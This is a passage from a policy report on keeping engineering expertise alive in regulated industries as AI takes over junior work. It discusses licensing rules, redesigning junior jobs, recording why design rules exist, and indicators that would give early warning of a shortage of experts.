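### Requiring supervised experience

Regulators could require several years of supervised work before anyone can approve safety evidence. American states generally require about four years of experience for a professional engineer's license, but most exempt engineers employed by manufacturers from licensing. Removing that exemption would give device makers a reason to provide supervised work.

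Such a rule would not create many junior posts if AI left firms needing only a few experts per product. Years of service are also a crude measure of competence, since someone could spend four years passing on an AI agent's work.

A requirement on the firm might achieve more. The competence rules in the three fields mainly concern the people who do today's work. An auditor could also ask who will replace each person who approves safety evidence and what the successor has worked on in the past year. A firm with no answer would have to start training someone. This would be cheap to try at a few companies, and it would alert managers to the problem years before an expert retires.

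### Redesigning the junior job

Subsidies and rules can create junior posts, but they don't guarantee that juniors get useful practice. Yu and Moon argue that individuals can't restore that practice on their own, so universities and employers have to build it into courses, jobs and the criteria for judging juniors. They draw on Manu Kapur's research on "productive failure", in which learners who struggled with an unfamiliar problem before being taught the answer understood it better than those taught first.

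A job built only around checking AI output would reverse that order, since the junior would always see the AI's answer first. The pump maker could instead have a junior write a test procedure from the requirement before looking at the agent's version, then explain each difference to a senior. This would also give the firm an independent check, since the agent will sometimes have missed something. Seniors could occasionally plant a fault in the agent's version to see whether the junior catches it.

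If one procedure takes four hours, a junior who does one a day spends half their time on it, which costs the employer about $50,000 a year in pay and benefits. That is much the same cost as before, so the employer might still need a grant to accept it.

No one has tested such a job in a regulated firm, and Kapur's work concerns learning in general, not engineers in their first job. Even so, this is the most promising remedy because a single company can start now without a new law, and because it is the only one aimed directly at the practice that junior engineers lose to AI.

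### Recording what experts know

Some organizations have kept very good records. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical illustrations from Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made most of the plutonium cores in the US nuclear stockpile before production ended in 1989. AI should make archives like this far more useful, because an engineer can ask a model a question instead of reading through every box.

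Records alone are not enough, as the missing impurity in Fogbank illustrates. People also ignore them. An NNSA report on an earlier warhead warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again", but the agency later assumed this about Fogbank. RAND found that some lessons from the submarine program had been "learned but forgotten (or ignored)".

Firms should still record what they can, since it costs little. The most valuable thing to write down is usually the reason for a design rule, including the accident or complaint that led to it. Experts often forget to mention reasons that seem obvious to them, so recording works best while a firm still has juniors who keep asking why.

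### What would give early warning

Senior posts that stay open for months and sharp rises in senior pay are late signs of a shortage of experts. A freeze on junior hiring barely reduces the number of seniors in its first two years, so by the time a firm struggles to replace experts, recovery will take several more years. The table lists signs that should appear sooner.

| Indicator | Where the numbers are | What should cause concern |
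|---|---|---|
| Juniors per 100 seniors on each type of product | Personnel files | Fewer than turnover requires (28 at the pump maker) |
| Share of test procedures and fault investigations that juniors do themselves | Signed test and complaint records | A fall while the number of juniors holds steady |
| Time from first day to first approval of someone else's safety evidence | Signed approvals | A steady lengthening |
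| People able to approve changes to each product, and how many could retire within five years | Approval lists and personnel files | One or two people left who are likely to stay |
| Years since the team last designed a new product | Project files | Longer than a newcomer takes to qualify |
| Enrollment in engineering subjects, separately from computing | Clearinghouse data | A fall like the one in computing |

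The share of work that juniors do themselves is the most valuable of these measures because it can fall while headcount holds steady. Medical device and avionics firms already keep most of the records needed to calculate it, but few have a reason to do so. A regulator or industry association could ask a few dozen firms for the figure every year, starting with records from before 2022, when juniors still wrote their own test procedures.
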